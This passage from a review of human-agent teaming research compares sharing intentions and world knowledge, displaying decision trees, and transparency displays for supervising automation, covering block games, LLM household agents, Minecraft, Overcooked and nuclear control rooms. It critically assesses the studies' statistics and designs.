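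Some newer agents that process images and text, such as those in *Beyond Prediction* (2026), write out the state they expect an action to lead to before they take it. A teammate could read this forecast without a probe, but it would help only if it affected what the agent did next. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that current agents make poor use of the futures they simulate.

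## Intentions compared with knowledge of the world, in block-fetching and household tasks

A plan decoded from an agent shows what the agent intends to do next. An agent can also share world knowledge, meaning facts about its surroundings, such as which room holds the cups. These facts may save a partner a search or let the partner work out where the agent will go. Researchers have compared world knowledge with intentions in a block-fetching game and, in October 2026, tested related kinds of information in simulated homes.

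### Searching rooms for coloured blocks

Matthew Johnson, Catholijn Jonker and colleagues introduced Blocks World for Teams, a teamwork test for both people and programs, in 2009. Players search rooms, usually nine, for coloured blocks and deliver them to a drop zone in a set order, such as red, white, yellow. Each player carries one block at a time and sees only the blocks in its current room. Players also cannot see each other, as Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) note in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, so without messages two players may search the same room or fetch the same block.

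"I am going to room B2" is an intention, and "room B2 holds a red block" is world knowledge. The two can convey some of the same information, as an invented example shows. Two players search nine rooms for the only red block, and each can search one room a minute. If they send no messages and each tries the rooms in a random order, they need 3.5 minutes on average. If they report every room they have finished, they need 3.0 minutes, because they waste time only when both pick the same room at the same moment. If they announce each room before setting off, they never search the same room and need 2.8 minutes. The announcements make the reports unnecessary, since an announced room soon becomes a searched one. But announcing rooms doesn't tell the partner what is in them. If a player comes across a white block on the way, saying where it is can save the partner from having to search for it next.

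### Teams made up only of programs

Early experiments had no human participants. *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance* (Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues, 2011) compared teams of three identical programs that shared nothing, world knowledge, intentions or both. Teams that shared only intentions took about as long as teams that shared only world knowledge, and teams that shared both were the fastest. When all six blocks had different colours, sharing only intentions or only world knowledge was no better than sharing nothing. This was a pilot, and the paper reports no significance tests.

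Later results conflicted. *Measuring sharedness of mental models and its relation to team performance* (Harbers, van Riemsdijk and Jonker, 2012) found that intentions helped more than world knowledge, while Wei, Hindriks and Jonker (2014) found the opposite. Singh, Sonenberg and Miller (2016) describe both results in *Communication and Shared Mental Models for Teams Performing Interdependent Tasks*. They suspected that the answer depends on how the team divides its work, so they varied the interdependence of the task across 1,440 games with teams of two or four programs.

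In the least interdependent version, where one program delivered the first three blocks and its partner the last three, sharing world knowledge saved more time than sharing intentions. A program that never fetches its partner's blocks gains little from learning which block the partner is trying to fetch, but a lot when the partner reports seeing a block the program needs. In the most interdependent version, any program could fetch any colour, and some blocks were so heavy that two programs had to lift them together. Sharing intentions saved more time in nearly every comparison there.

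Intentions also became more important when the team grew from two programs to four, because two programs now shared each job and could go for the same block. This may explain the earlier disagreement, since the 2012 teams resembled these larger ones. In a further test, four programs worked as two pairs. They finished sooner when they shared their intentions only within their pair and what they had seen with everyone than when they did the reverse (p = 0.009).

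Sharing more did not always help. In the larger teams, several programs sometimes went to fetch the same useful block after one reported it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends on the rules they wrote for reacting to messages. A person might react more sensibly.

Studies also draw the line between the two kinds of message in different places. Singh and colleagues counted "I have delivered the red block" as an intention, because it implies that the sender is about to start something new. In one of the Delft experiments described below, the same message counted as world knowledge. This message prevents a wasted trip, and the time saved counts toward whichever category includes it.

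### Three student experiments at Delft

In 2021, three bachelor students at TU Delft, working with the same supervisors, studied people playing the game with agents. In *Influence of shared information on predictability in human-agent teams*, Nagy, Verhagen and colleagues (2021) had 27 people each play with one of four agents. One agent shared world knowledge, one shared its current and upcoming actions, one shared both, and one shared both with explanations. The researchers paused the game and asked players what the agent would do next, such as which room it would enter.

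In *Sharing human mental model with an AI agent to achieve team effectiveness*, Nawar, Verhagen and colleagues (2021) tested two-way communication between 24 people and an agent. One group exchanged no messages with the agent, and the others exchanged world knowledge, intentions or both. The table gives times in ticks of the game's clock. The two experiments used different maps, so times can't be compared between them.

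| Information shared | Moves predicted (Nagy) | Time (Nagy) | Time (Nawar) | Trust, 1 to 5 (Nawar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | not tested | not tested | 1,904 | 3.90 |
| World knowledge | 82% | 734 | 1,372 | 3.06 |
| Intentions | 89% | 766 | 1,185 | 4.15 |
| Both | 85% | 738 | 1,165 | 3.85 |
| Both, with explanations | 89% | 920 | not tested | not tested |

Nagy and colleagues found no significant difference in how well people predicted the agent. The paper reports an impossible p-value of 1.31, but the test statistic implies about 0.87. The task was so simple that participants could often guess correctly before the agent sent any messages. The researchers also planned the pauses so that the agent's messages would not give away the answer. This makes the questions a fair test of whether people understood the agent's habits, but it removes the main advantage of an announced intention,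 which is that the partner does not have to guess.

Teams with the explaining agent took 20% to 25% longer than the others, perhaps because people had more to read. Times in that group varied widely, so the difference could be due to chance. The paper also reports a strong positive correlation (0.72) between prediction and efficiency. Correlating the four groups' average predictions with their average times gives the same figure, which means that groups that predicted better tended to be slower, but four data points are too few to be evidence of anything. In an earlier experiment with the same game, Harbers and colleagues found that agents' explanations improved people's experience but did not always improve the team's performance.

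In the experiment by Nawar and colleagues, every group that exchanged information finished significantly sooner than the silent group. Exchanging intentions cut the average time by 38% and exchanging world knowledge cut it by 28%, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.67). Some of the time was saved because the agent skipped rooms that the person had announced. The result therefore supports exchanging intentions in both directions, but does not show how much people gained from knowing the agent's intentions.

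People who exchanged only world knowledge with the agent trusted it less than those who exchanged intentions (p = 0.003). They also trusted it less than those who exchanged nothing. Their agent didn't tell them when it delivered a block, so some people carried a block to the drop zone only to find that the team no longer needed it. An agent that communicates but leaves out useful information may seem less trustworthy than one that doesn't communicate at all.

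van der Kruk, Jorge and colleagues (2021) turned the question round in *The Influence of Information Sharing on the Predictability of the Human*. Twenty people sent messages to an agent, and the agent's program recorded how probable it considered each of their actions. Multiplying these figures gives the probability of everything the person did in the game. It averaged 43% when people shared intentions, 28% when they shared both kinds of information, 0.6% when they shared world knowledge and less than one in ten million when they shared nothing.

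These differences result partly from how the score was calculated. The program raised an action's probability to 100% whenever a message implied that action, so the score largely reflects whether people sent enough messages at the right time. One announced intention often covered two actions, such as walking to a room and searching it. Sharing world knowledge took one message per action, and people had to send it while the action was under way, which some found demanding.

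Completion times hardly differed between the groups (p = 0.92), but teams made fewer moves when people shared intentions than when they shared nothing (p = 0.02). In the first ONERA experiment, participants likewise pressed fewer keys, but scores were no higher.

### How much groups of five to seven people can show

With six people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference is at least about 1.8 times the usual spread between people. Nawar's silent group was slower than the intentions group by about 2.5 times that spread, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap between the intentions and world-knowledge groups was only 0.6 times the spread, and reliably detecting a gap that small would take about 40 people in each group.

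The predictions in Nagy's experiment varied so much between people that the groups would have had to differ by nearly 30 percentage points for the experiment to detect a difference. Even the lowest group was right 82% of the time, so no other group could have done that much better. The lack of a detected difference therefore doesn't show that the messages were equally useful.

The participants were mostly students in their early twenties. Many of Nagy's participants knew the experimenter personally, and the project had to fit into ten weeks. All three experiments can suggest what to test on a larger scale, and some communication is probably better than none, but the experiments can't establish whether intentions are more useful than world knowledge.

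A larger experiment, with human players only, gives some support to sharing intentions. In *Implicit Coordination Strategies for Effective Team Communication*, Butchibabu and colleagues (2016) had 13 teams of four play the block game using ready-made messages. In the most complex task, with six blocks in a mixed order of colours, the five fastest teams sent more messages about their next goals, relative to status updates, than the five slowest did (p = 0.039). The messages may not have caused the speed, because the researchers did not assign teams a way of communicating. Players who think ahead may finish sooner and also have more plans to announce.

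### Two language models in one house

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study with no human participants. It placed a simulated human and a robot in homes with several rooms and gave them 1,000 household tasks, such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. The tasks come from PARTNR, a benchmark for pairs of agents. Separate copies of the same language model controlled the two partners. Both knew where the rooms and furniture were but had to find the objects. Only the human could clean, fill, pour or switch things on, so the robot could not finish every task alone.

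The partners never told each other their intentions or plans. The researchers switched three other things on or off:

- **Partner's state.** While both were in the same room, each received a short description of what the other was visibly doing, such as "Picking apple_0".
- **Object knowledge.** While both were in the same room, their records of where objects were and what condition they were in were brought into line, with no indication of which partner had supplied a fact.
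- **Prediction.** Each time a model chose an action, it first had to name its partner's next one.

Three switches with two settings each make eight combinations. The researchers ran each combination with four models, for a total of 32,000 attempts. The table shows the results without prediction. Wasted effort is the share of actions that moved objects unnecessarily, and steps measure how long the task took in the simulator.

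| Model | Neither | Partner's state | Object knowledge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.3%; 4,214 steps | 58.5%; 4,022 | 69.6%; 4,914 | 58.5%; 3,781 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.4%; 3,056 steps | 36.5%; 3,425 | 43.0%; 3,041 | 36.5%; 3,095 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 44.3%; 4,118 steps | 33.0%; 3,193 | 38.2%; 3,081 | 33.3%; 2,911 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2%; 3,857 steps | 28.1%; 3,112 | 34.8%; 2,951 | 27.5%; 2,794 |

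Seeing the partner's state reduced wasted effort for all four models. Object knowledge cut the number of steps by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek. Szlatincsán and colleagues conclude that seeing the partner's state mainly improves the quality of the work, while object knowledge mainly improves its speed.

The effects of the two kinds of information overlapped. For Gemini and DeepSeek, seeing the partner's state also cut the number of steps, by 22% and 19%, and object knowledge also reduced wasted effort. Neither changed success rates much. The state setting also showed which objects the partner could see at that moment, so some of its benefit may come from world knowledge.

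A further test better separates knowledge of intentions from knowledge of the world. The researchers gave both Llama models complete, constantly updated knowledge of every object in the house, though partners with this knowledge could still both go to fetch the same cup. Tasks became 43% shorter, but 94% of the wasted effort remained for the smaller model and 86% for the larger one.

Object knowledge alone lowered the smallest model's success rate from 60.9% to 54.3%. The researchers suspect that the model could not infer why objects had suddenly appeared or moved in its records, since nothing linked the changes to its partner. They did not test this, but labelling each fact with its source would be a simple way to do so.

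Sharing information saved time mostly at the end of the task, after the robot had finished and the human was still working alone. The robot usually finished first, perhaps because an object often has to reach the sink before anyone can clean it. Sharing information hardly changed how the partners divided the work. A designer who counts only the robot's completed jobs would miss the time the human spends finishing alone.

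### When guessing makes the team worse

Four models, each with four combinations of state and object knowledge, give 16 comparisons between runs with and without prediction. Requiring a prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of them, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. The exception was the smallest model with object knowledge alone, which improved by 1.9 points, less than the uncertainty of the comparison. The success rate fell by an average of 3.9 points across all 16 comparisons.

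Wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, so the models did not simply get in each other's way. Szlatincsán and colleagues think the models acted on their guesses too early. A robot that expects the human to fetch the last plate may leave it alone, and if the human has other plans, the plate stays on the table. DeepSeek's results fit this explanation. As its robot got better at guessing the type of the human's action, from 28% correct to 49%, the drop in performance from prediction shrank from 7.1 points to 2.4. The other models did not follow this pattern closely, and the Llama models did not follow it at all.

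The instruction to predict may also have done harm by lengthening the prompt, since it came with a list of the partner's possible actions. The models had to fit their reasoning, the prediction and their own action into 250 tokens, a little under 200 English words, so they may have had less room to reason about their own work.

Prediction did make the models mention their partners far more often, in 55% to 100% of their planning steps, compared with 10% to 53% without it. Someone who read only this reasoning might have thought that teamwork had improved.

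### Recognising an action that has already begun

The two partners plan at different moments, so one is usually in the middle of an action when the other predicts what it will do. The researchers therefore scored every prediction twice. Under the lenient score, a prediction counted as correct if it matched either the partner's current action or its next one. Under the strict score, it had to match the next action. For example, if the human is carrying a cup to the table and will then put it down, the robot's prediction "walk to the table" is correct under the lenient score but wrong under the strict one.

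Accuracy for the type of action, such as walking or picking up, was more than a third lower under the strict score. The best strict result was 35%, which rose to 46% when the model had the location of every object.

Much of the apparent benefit of seeing the partner's state also disappeared with complete knowledge of the house. With limited knowledge, seeing that state raised the larger Llama model's lenient accuracy by 14 points but its strict accuracy by only 6 to 7. With complete knowledge, the lenient score still rose by 7 to 9 points, but the strict score stayed the same or fell, so the model got better at describing what its partner was doing but not at predicting what would come next.

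In situation awareness, naming the current action is level 1 and naming the next one is level 3. Recognizing the current action can still save time if it happens early enough. People who worked with the tea-making robot got a head start by inferring the goal of a reach after it had begun. A partner who sees the human heading for the table with a cup can leave that cup alone, but needs to know what the human will do afterwards to have the next object ready.

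The same distinction affects the Delft result for messages from people to an agent. The messages "door opened" and "block grabbed" counted towards predictability although the person sent them during the action, so part of the predictability score measured recognition.

### A simulated human is not a person

The study gives good evidence about how these four models work together. The researchers ran each combination only once, but 15 of the 16 comparisons showed a fall, which is hard to attribute to chance. The study is much weaker evidence about a person working with a robot. Both partners ran on the same model, so each could in principle predict the other by asking what it would do itself. A person has different habits, and a robot that has to infer that person's goal may do worse. None of the four models was among the strongest available in October 2026, and better ones may lose less when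 they have to predict a partner's goal.

People also get some of this information without a display. Someone in the same room as a robot can see it picking up an apple, whereas the models needed a text description. The comparable design for a person would show what the robot is doing in another room, where neither simulated partner received any details.

In the household tasks, the models did worse when they had to predict what their partner would do, because they predicted it badly. This is not evidence against announcing intentions, since players in the block game who announced a room had already chosen it. Nobody has yet run the household tasks with partners who could tell each other their next action, which would show whether announcements prevent the mistakes caused by poor predictions.

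## Building a Minecraft house with an AI that displays its decision rules

If an agent announces only its next action, its partner has to guess what it would do if the partner did something else. Predicting that requires knowing the agent's policy. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, 2021) displayed an agent's policy on the screen while people worked with it.

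A person and an agent had to build a four-level house of 89 pieces as quickly as possible in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with them. The agent could chop wood, mine stone and craft planks, sticks and tools. The person could also gather and craft, and only the person could build. The two could not talk, and they exchanged materials through a chest. The agent kept two pieces of each material and put the rest in the chest. In every version of the experiment, the person's screen included a live view of what the agent was seeing.

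The agent chose its actions with a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. It used one tree to infer what the person was doing, then a second to pick its own action. The researchers wrote the trees by hand and adjusted their thresholds in a pilot study with 30 people to make the agent helpful. The first tree never changed, but the second had five versions for different phases of the build.

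### What a tree shows that a phrase does not

Paleja and colleagues compared three displays. One gave no information about the agent's decisions. Another gave a short status phrase, such as "Chop Birch Wood", which amounts to the agent's current intention. The third showed the whole tree, with the active branch highlighted. Each tree asked two questions on the way to an action, so it had four possible endings. An invented tree of the same size could look like this:

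- Is the person chopping wood?
  - **Yes.** Does the agent have a pickaxe?
    - **Yes:** mine cobblestone.
    - **No:** craft a pickaxe.
  - **No.** Does the chest hold fewer than ten pieces of wood?
    - **Yes:** chop birch wood.
    - **No:** craft planks.

Suppose the person is building, the chest holds four pieces of wood and the agent has a pickaxe. The status phrase is "Chop Birch Wood", which doesn't show what the agent will do if the person collects the wood instead. The "yes" branch of the decision tree shows that the agent will then mine cobblestone, once it has finished its current action. The tree also gives the person some control over the agent, which they cannot talk to. If the house needs cobblestone, they can start chopping wood to make the agent mine.

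This works only while the tree is small, because each extra level of questions can double the number of endings. Given enough time, people read small trees better than neural networks. For the doctoral thesis *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Human-Robot Collaboration*, Paleja (2023) had 34 people work out by hand how a driving program would accelerate and change lanes. They were more accurate with a tree than with a neural network (p < 0.05), but they did not have to drive at the same time.

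### Pausing the game to ask questions

In the first Minecraft experiment, 48 people watched a person and the agent play for about ten minutes with each display. Every two minutes, they answered nine multiple-choice questions, three for each level of situation awareness.

| Level | Example of a question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1: what is happening | How many pieces of wood are in the chest? | No significant difference |
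| 2: what it means | Does the robot take into account whether it has a pickaxe? | Phrase better than no display (p < 0.05); tree better than no display (p < 0.001) and better than the phrase (p < 0.05) |
| 3: what will happen next | What has to be true for the robot to mine cobblestone? | Tree better than no display (p < 0.05) |

Paleja and colleagues think the live view of the agent's screen already gave people what they needed for level 1. They plot the scores without giving the numbers, but their test statistics show that the gain was more consistent at level 2 than at level 3. At level 2, consistency was 0.36 on a scale from 0 (the order in which people's scores ranked the displays varied at random) to 1 (the order was the same for everyone). At level 3, the display accounted for about 8% of the variation in scores that remained after allowing for differences between people.

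The questions were well suited to the tree. Many level 2 questions asked which facts the agent considers or which actions its current rules allow, and a tree lists both. Four of the six level 3 questions asked what conditions would lead to a particular action, which a tree also shows. Only one asked directly what the agent would do next. The experiment therefore shows that people can read and use a tree of this size, but it is weaker evidence that they can use it to predict the agent's next move. Participants also had nothing else to do while they watched.

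### Faster novices and slower experts

The second experiment measured joint work. The 30 participants were 18 to 23 years old and had each played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. They first built the house alone and then three more times with the agent, once with each display, in random order. The researchers told them they were working with three different agents, but the program was always the same. Before each build, participants watched a short video about the display. Before using the tree, they also answered questions to check that they could read it.

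The times for building alone fell into two clusters, so Paleja and colleagues classed the 17 faster builders as experts and the 13 slower ones as novices, though the novices also knew the game.

Novices finished faster with the status phrase than with either the tree or no display (p < 0.05 for both), and they were no faster with the tree than with no display. The type of display accounted for about 30% of the remaining variation in their times. Experts took longer with a display than without one (t = 2.09, p ≈ 0.044). That test combined the phrase and the tree, so it does not show whether the phrase alone slowed them down. As in the first experiment, the paper plots the differences without printing the times, so it is hard to say how large they were in minutes.

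For half the participants, the display also showed the agent's inference about what the person was doing. Experts in this group took longer than experts who saw only how the agent chose its own actions (p ≈ 0.04). The extra information made no significant difference to novices.

The gap between novices and experts needs replication. The researchers divided the participants after looking at their data, and they report a separate test for each group instead of testing directly whether the displays affected the groups differently. People also get faster with each house they build. Random ordering evens this out in a large group, but 13 people cannot be spread equally over the six possible orders. If several novices got the phrase last, practice would have made the phrase look better than it was.

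People felt closer to the agent and rated it as more intelligent and a better teammate when they saw its tree than when they saw nothing. Paleja and colleagues combined the ratings of novices and experts because the two groups gave similar ratings, so experts apparently liked a display that did not make them faster. Trust was higher with the tree only among people who did not see the agent's inference about them.

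### Did the experts lose time by reading?

Paleja and colleagues suggest that paying attention to the display took experts more time than it saved. The agent was designed to help, so experienced players may have found its behaviour unsurprising. As in the earlier route-choice example, a display may not be worth reading for someone who can already guess what a partner will do.

Experts who had more to read were slower, which supports this account, although that comparison is between two small groups of different people. The live view also supports it, because an expert who sees the agent facing a birch tree learns little from the words "Chop Birch Wood", while a slower player may find the words easier to take in than a moving picture. Fernandes and Sardinha also cite a 2023 experiment by Rui Zhang and colleagues, in which a hidden person played the AI. People liked a teammate that volunteered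 information, but too many messages distracted them, especially once the pair had settled into a routine.

The workload ratings fit less well with the idea that experts lost time reading the display. After every build, participants rated how demanding the task had been on a standard questionnaire, and their ratings did not differ significantly between displays. With 30 people, the questionnaire could have missed a small increase. The paper also reports no measure of where people looked, so experts may instead have spent the time trying to use the tree, for example by leaving the house to chop wood so that the agent would mine stone. A shorter display would help if reading was the problem, but if the time went on steering the agent, the designer would do better to improve the agent or let people give it direct orders.

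The experiment's design made the trees unusually demanding to use. Because the agent's rules changed between phases, a player who had learned one tree soon had to study another. A separate rule, not shown in the trees, decided when to switch trees based on the available materials and the progress of the house, so a player could read the current tree correctly and still make a wrong prediction when the phase changed. Each person also used the trees for only one house. Someone who worked with a single unchanging tree for a week could memorise it and stop looking at it, so the experiment provides little evidence about how demanding such a display is in the long run.

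All three agents ran the same program, so people who had already seen its tree could use what they had learned when they later built without a display. Any knowledge they carried over would have made the displays look less useful, though believing that they had a new partner may have limited how much they used it.

Only the person could place blocks. Knowing the agent's next action saved time if it stopped both partners from gathering the same material or kept the person from waiting at the chest. A fast player who could gather whatever was missing depended less on the agent, so had less to gain from predicting its actions.

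### Editing the tree between games

A later experiment removed the need to read and play at the same time. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) showed people an agent's decision tree between games of *Overcooked* and let some of them change it. The researchers also changed the game's timing so that both cooks moved at the same moment, which kept the agent from scoring through speed alone.

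Part of the motivation came from watching a trained agent fail to adapt. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, a player tried to save steps by passing ingredients across the counter. The agent froze for about 80% of the remaining time, and the team scored nothing. When the player worked separately instead, the team scored 40. An explanation might help the player understand why the agent froze, but the player's plan would work only if the agent's policy changed.

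The agent in this experiment learned its tree through practice. Learning by small adjustments is difficult with yes-or-no questions, because a slightly different threshold usually leaves the answer unchanged. The researchers therefore started with soft questions, whose answers lie between 0 and 1:

*y* = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(**w** · **x** − *b*)))

Here **x** describes the kitchen, **w** contains the weight of each fact, *b* is the threshold and α sets how sharply the answer changes near the threshold. If **w** · **x** exceeds *b* by 2 and α is 1, the answer is 0.88. The program then keeps only one fact per question and turns the answer into a yes or no. The agent acts on that yes or no, while training adjusts the weights as though the answer were still a number between 0 and 1. A final step prunes branches that the agent can never reach.

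After pruning, the trees had two endings in one kitchen and three in the other. They were easy to read but did not make the agent fully predictable, because each ending gave probabilities for several actions. An ending might lead to fetching an onion 80% of the time and a dish 20%. Trees with a single action at each ending would have been clearer, but they performed worse in training.

Fifty people, ten per condition, played four games in each kitchen. The researchers told them to aim for the highest score in the last game.

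| Agent | What happened between games | Did scores rise over four games in the open kitchen? |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, edited by the person | The person could change its questions, actions and probabilities | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Tree, retrained | The agent trained for five minutes using recent games, and the person saw the new tree | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Fixed tree, visible | The person looked at the tree | No |
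| Fixed tree, hidden | The person saw nothing | No |
| Neural network trained by fictitious co-play | The person saw nothing | No |

In the open kitchen, called Optional Collaboration, the cooks could work separately, but soups that combined onions and tomatoes earned more points. In the other kitchen, Forced Coordination, they had to pass items across a barrier, and none of the groups improved significantly.

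Seeing the fixed tree brought no detectable benefit in either kitchen over playing with the same agent without seeing its tree. Reading the tree took no time away from the game, so distraction cannot explain this result. Distraction may still explain the experts' slower times in Minecraft, but removing it was not enough to make a tree useful. With only ten people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The agent also played poorly, so knowing what it would do may have offered little help in making the soup.

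In the open kitchen, people who could edit the tree reached higher best scores than those with a fixed tree, whether visible or hidden (p < 0.05). They did not differ significantly from people who played with the neural network. In Forced Coordination, teams with the neural network beat all four groups with trees, including the editors, although a few editors surpassed the best neural network team in their third or fourth game.

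The neural network started as the stronger player, having averaged 403 points with its training partner in Forced Coordination and 295 in the open kitchen, compared with 315 and 171 for the trees. The experiment therefore shows only that a readable policy did not make up for weaker play, not that people work better with an agent they cannot read. Nobody came close to the 408 points that two simple hand-written programs scored in the open kitchen by sharing ingredients.

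It is also unclear how much the editors gained from knowing their partner's rules. They changed the agent and learned about it at the same time, and a better agent would have raised their scores even if they hadn't known its rules. Researchers could separate these effects by giving an edited agent to new players and showing its decision tree to only half of them.

Editing suited some people much better than others. In the open kitchen, participants who already knew decision trees well improved more over the four games (p < 0.01). Ratings of how easy the editing screen was to use varied widely, with a mean of 58 and a standard deviation of 28. Skill at the game is different from skill at reading trees, so a designer who wants to know who will benefit from a tree should measure both.

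Newer methods may produce trees that play better from the start. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a language model writes a policy for *Overcooked* as two text trees, one for inferring what the partner is doing and one for choosing the agent's own action. The Minecraft agent has the same division. The model revises the trees using earlier versions and their scores, and a further prompt turns the text into a program.

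### Announcements that the agent keeps

In their *Overcooked* experiment, Fernandes and Sardinha found lower average scores with announcements, though the difference could be due to chance. They link this result to the slower times of the Minecraft experts. Their own participants were also experienced gamers, averaging 8.1 on a ten-point scale of familiarity with video games, and 84% played at least once a week.

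This is weak evidence that novices and experts differ. Only 8% of the participants rated their familiarity below 6, so there were almost no novices to compare with the experts. Also, someone who plays other games every week may be new to *Overcooked*, whereas the Minecraft researchers had timed people on the task itself.

In Minecraft, people rated their teamwork with the agent higher when they saw its decision tree, whereas in *Overcooked*, people felt a weaker bond with an agent that spoke its intentions aloud. The computer voice may have contributed to the weaker bond, because its quality depended on each person's browser.

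A more likely reason is how long each agent stuck to its choices. The Minecraft agent finished one action before selecting another, so "Chop Birch Wood" stayed true until the wood was gone. The *Overcooked* agent chose its subtask again ten times a second and could drop an announced plan at any moment. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest training it to commit to a subtask for longer, which would make its announcements more reliable but slow its reactions when its partner did something unexpected. One of their participants also complained that "I couldn't tell it to act differently".

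## Operators supervising autonomous vehicles and industrial plants

People who supervise drones, ships or power plants usually have authority over the AI agent, unlike the *Overcooked* player who complained about being unable to redirect theirs. The agent either proposes a plan and waits for an answer, or runs a process while a person watches and steps in if something goes wrong. Supervisors can overrule the agent, so they need to know its plan and judge whether it is any good.

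### Plans, reasons and outcomes

The best-known scheme for such displays comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) divide what an agent can show into three levels. Level 1 covers its current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 covers its reasons, including constraints such as fuel or terrain. Level 3 covers the outcomes it expects, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain the forecast is.

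The display's levels are numbered after the three levels of situation awareness, but the two schemes do not match exactly. Level 1 of the display includes what the agent intends to do next, and knowing this counts as level 3 of situation awareness. Level 2 of the display explains that intention. A display can also skip level 2. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome.

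One system they describe, the planner IMPACT, lets one person direct a mixed group of unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. The table applies display elements from their report to an invented mission in which a vehicle must inspect an unknown ship near a pier.

| Level | On the screen | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1: plan | A map with a dashed route from patrol boat 2 to the pier, shaded danger areas, and gauges for fuel and speed | The planner wants to send boat 2 |
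| 2: reasons | Larger icons for vehicles that would arrive sooner, and fainter icons for those less suited to the task; drone 1 is large but faint. Coloured blocks show the fuel each plan uses, with a red line at the refuelling limit | Drone 1 would arrive first but is poorly equipped, and boat 2 has enough fuel |
| 3: outcomes | A timeline that puts boat 2 at the pier in nine minutes, an estimated chance of success, a yellow warning beside an old weather report, and a wide band around the route | The plan will probably work, but the weather could upset it |

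With level 1 alone, the operator sees the planner pass over the nearest vehicle and cannot tell whether it has made a mistake.

Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with each addition, because the operator would have more to read. They proposed limiting the increase by having the program do calculations for the operator and by using graphics, since people can take in a faint icon faster than a list of sensors.

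### Accepting good plans and refusing bad ones

A supervisor can go wrong by overriding a good plan or by accepting a bad one. Chen and colleagues want transparency to reduce both mistakes, but they do not expect it to raise trust in general. A display that reveals an agent is unreliable should lower trust in it.

They borrow their categories from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell good from bad from the general readiness to say yes. Let *H* be the share of good plans that the operator accepts and *F* the share of bad plans that the operator accepts. The ability to tell them apart is

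*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. In the invented example below, the agent's plan is right 75% of the time, and the operator can always switch to a second plan that is right whenever the first is wrong.

| Operator | Accepts good plans | Accepts bad plans | *d*′ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 75.0% |
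| Sees the plan | 90% | 40% | 1.5 | 82.5% |
| Sees the plan and becomes more cautious | 75% | 20% | 1.5 | 76.3% |
| Sees the plan and the reasons | 90% | 20% | 2.1 | 87.5% |

If this operator only becomes more cautious, they perform worse because they reject more good plans than bad ones. Knowing the AI's reasons helps if it lets the operator reject bad plans without also rejecting good ones.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested this with a simulated group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the agent recommended a best plan and a backup, and the participant chose between them. Each participant used three displays. One showed the basic plan, a second added the agent's reasons, and a third also added forecasts and their uncertainty.

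As the displays showed more information, participants accepted more of the correct recommendations and rejected more of the incorrect ones. They did not take significantly longer to respond, and neither a workload questionnaire nor eye tracking showed a significant increase in mental effort. Much of the added information appeared as colours, faded icons and other graphics, which may be why it added so little time. The results for trust were less consistent and held only for certain blocks of the data, as Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*.

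Even the simplest display told participants what the agent proposed to do, so the experiment measured the benefit of adding reasons and forecasts to an intention they already knew. The ONERA cooking experiments instead compared showing the intention with hiding it.

In later experiments with a similar task, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues reported that fuller displays made people more accurate in using an adviser's recommendations (*Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 2025). Letting people choose how much to see did not improve accuracy beyond a fixed setting. In the first experiment, 73 students chose the better of two vehicles in 150 missions. The researchers based the sample size on the average gain in their earlier studies, 0.43 standard deviations. With a gain of that size, about two people in three do better with the fuller display.

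Knowing an adviser's confidence is less useful than knowing its reasons, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024). The adviser was right 75% of the time. Its less transparent display showed how much weight it gave to each vehicle's capabilities, and its more transparent one also showed how it had made its calculations. Some participants also saw how confident it was in each recommendation. This had no overall effect on their performance because, when the adviser was less confident, they rejected more bad recommendations but also accepted fewer good ones, like the cautious operator in the table. They also took longer and reported more workload when its confidence was lower.

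### The nuclear control room

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator with licensed crews, rather than students who have little to lose when choosing between two drones.

In the first two, the automation consisted of many small devices, such as controllers and protection systems, each handling one part of the plant. The crews had to run the plant and respond to failures. The more transparent version showed what each device was doing next to the component it controlled. It also had detailed displays of controllers and programs, and announced some of the automation's activities aloud.

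Crews using this version responded faster to both minor and major disturbances, noticed more deviations and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up. They also rated the work as less complex. They did not rate their own situation awareness differently in the first experiment, where the system reported which equipment had failed but not why. In the second experiment, crews rated it higher when spoken messages also gave the cause.

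In the third experiment, a single program took over the procedures and carried out a cold start of the whole plant, while the crew monitored it and intervened if it was interrupted. Two extra displays showed the program's current step, its upcoming and completed actions, and any alerts. The displays did not improve situation awareness, workload or goal achievement, and crews with them detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked less information than crews without them.

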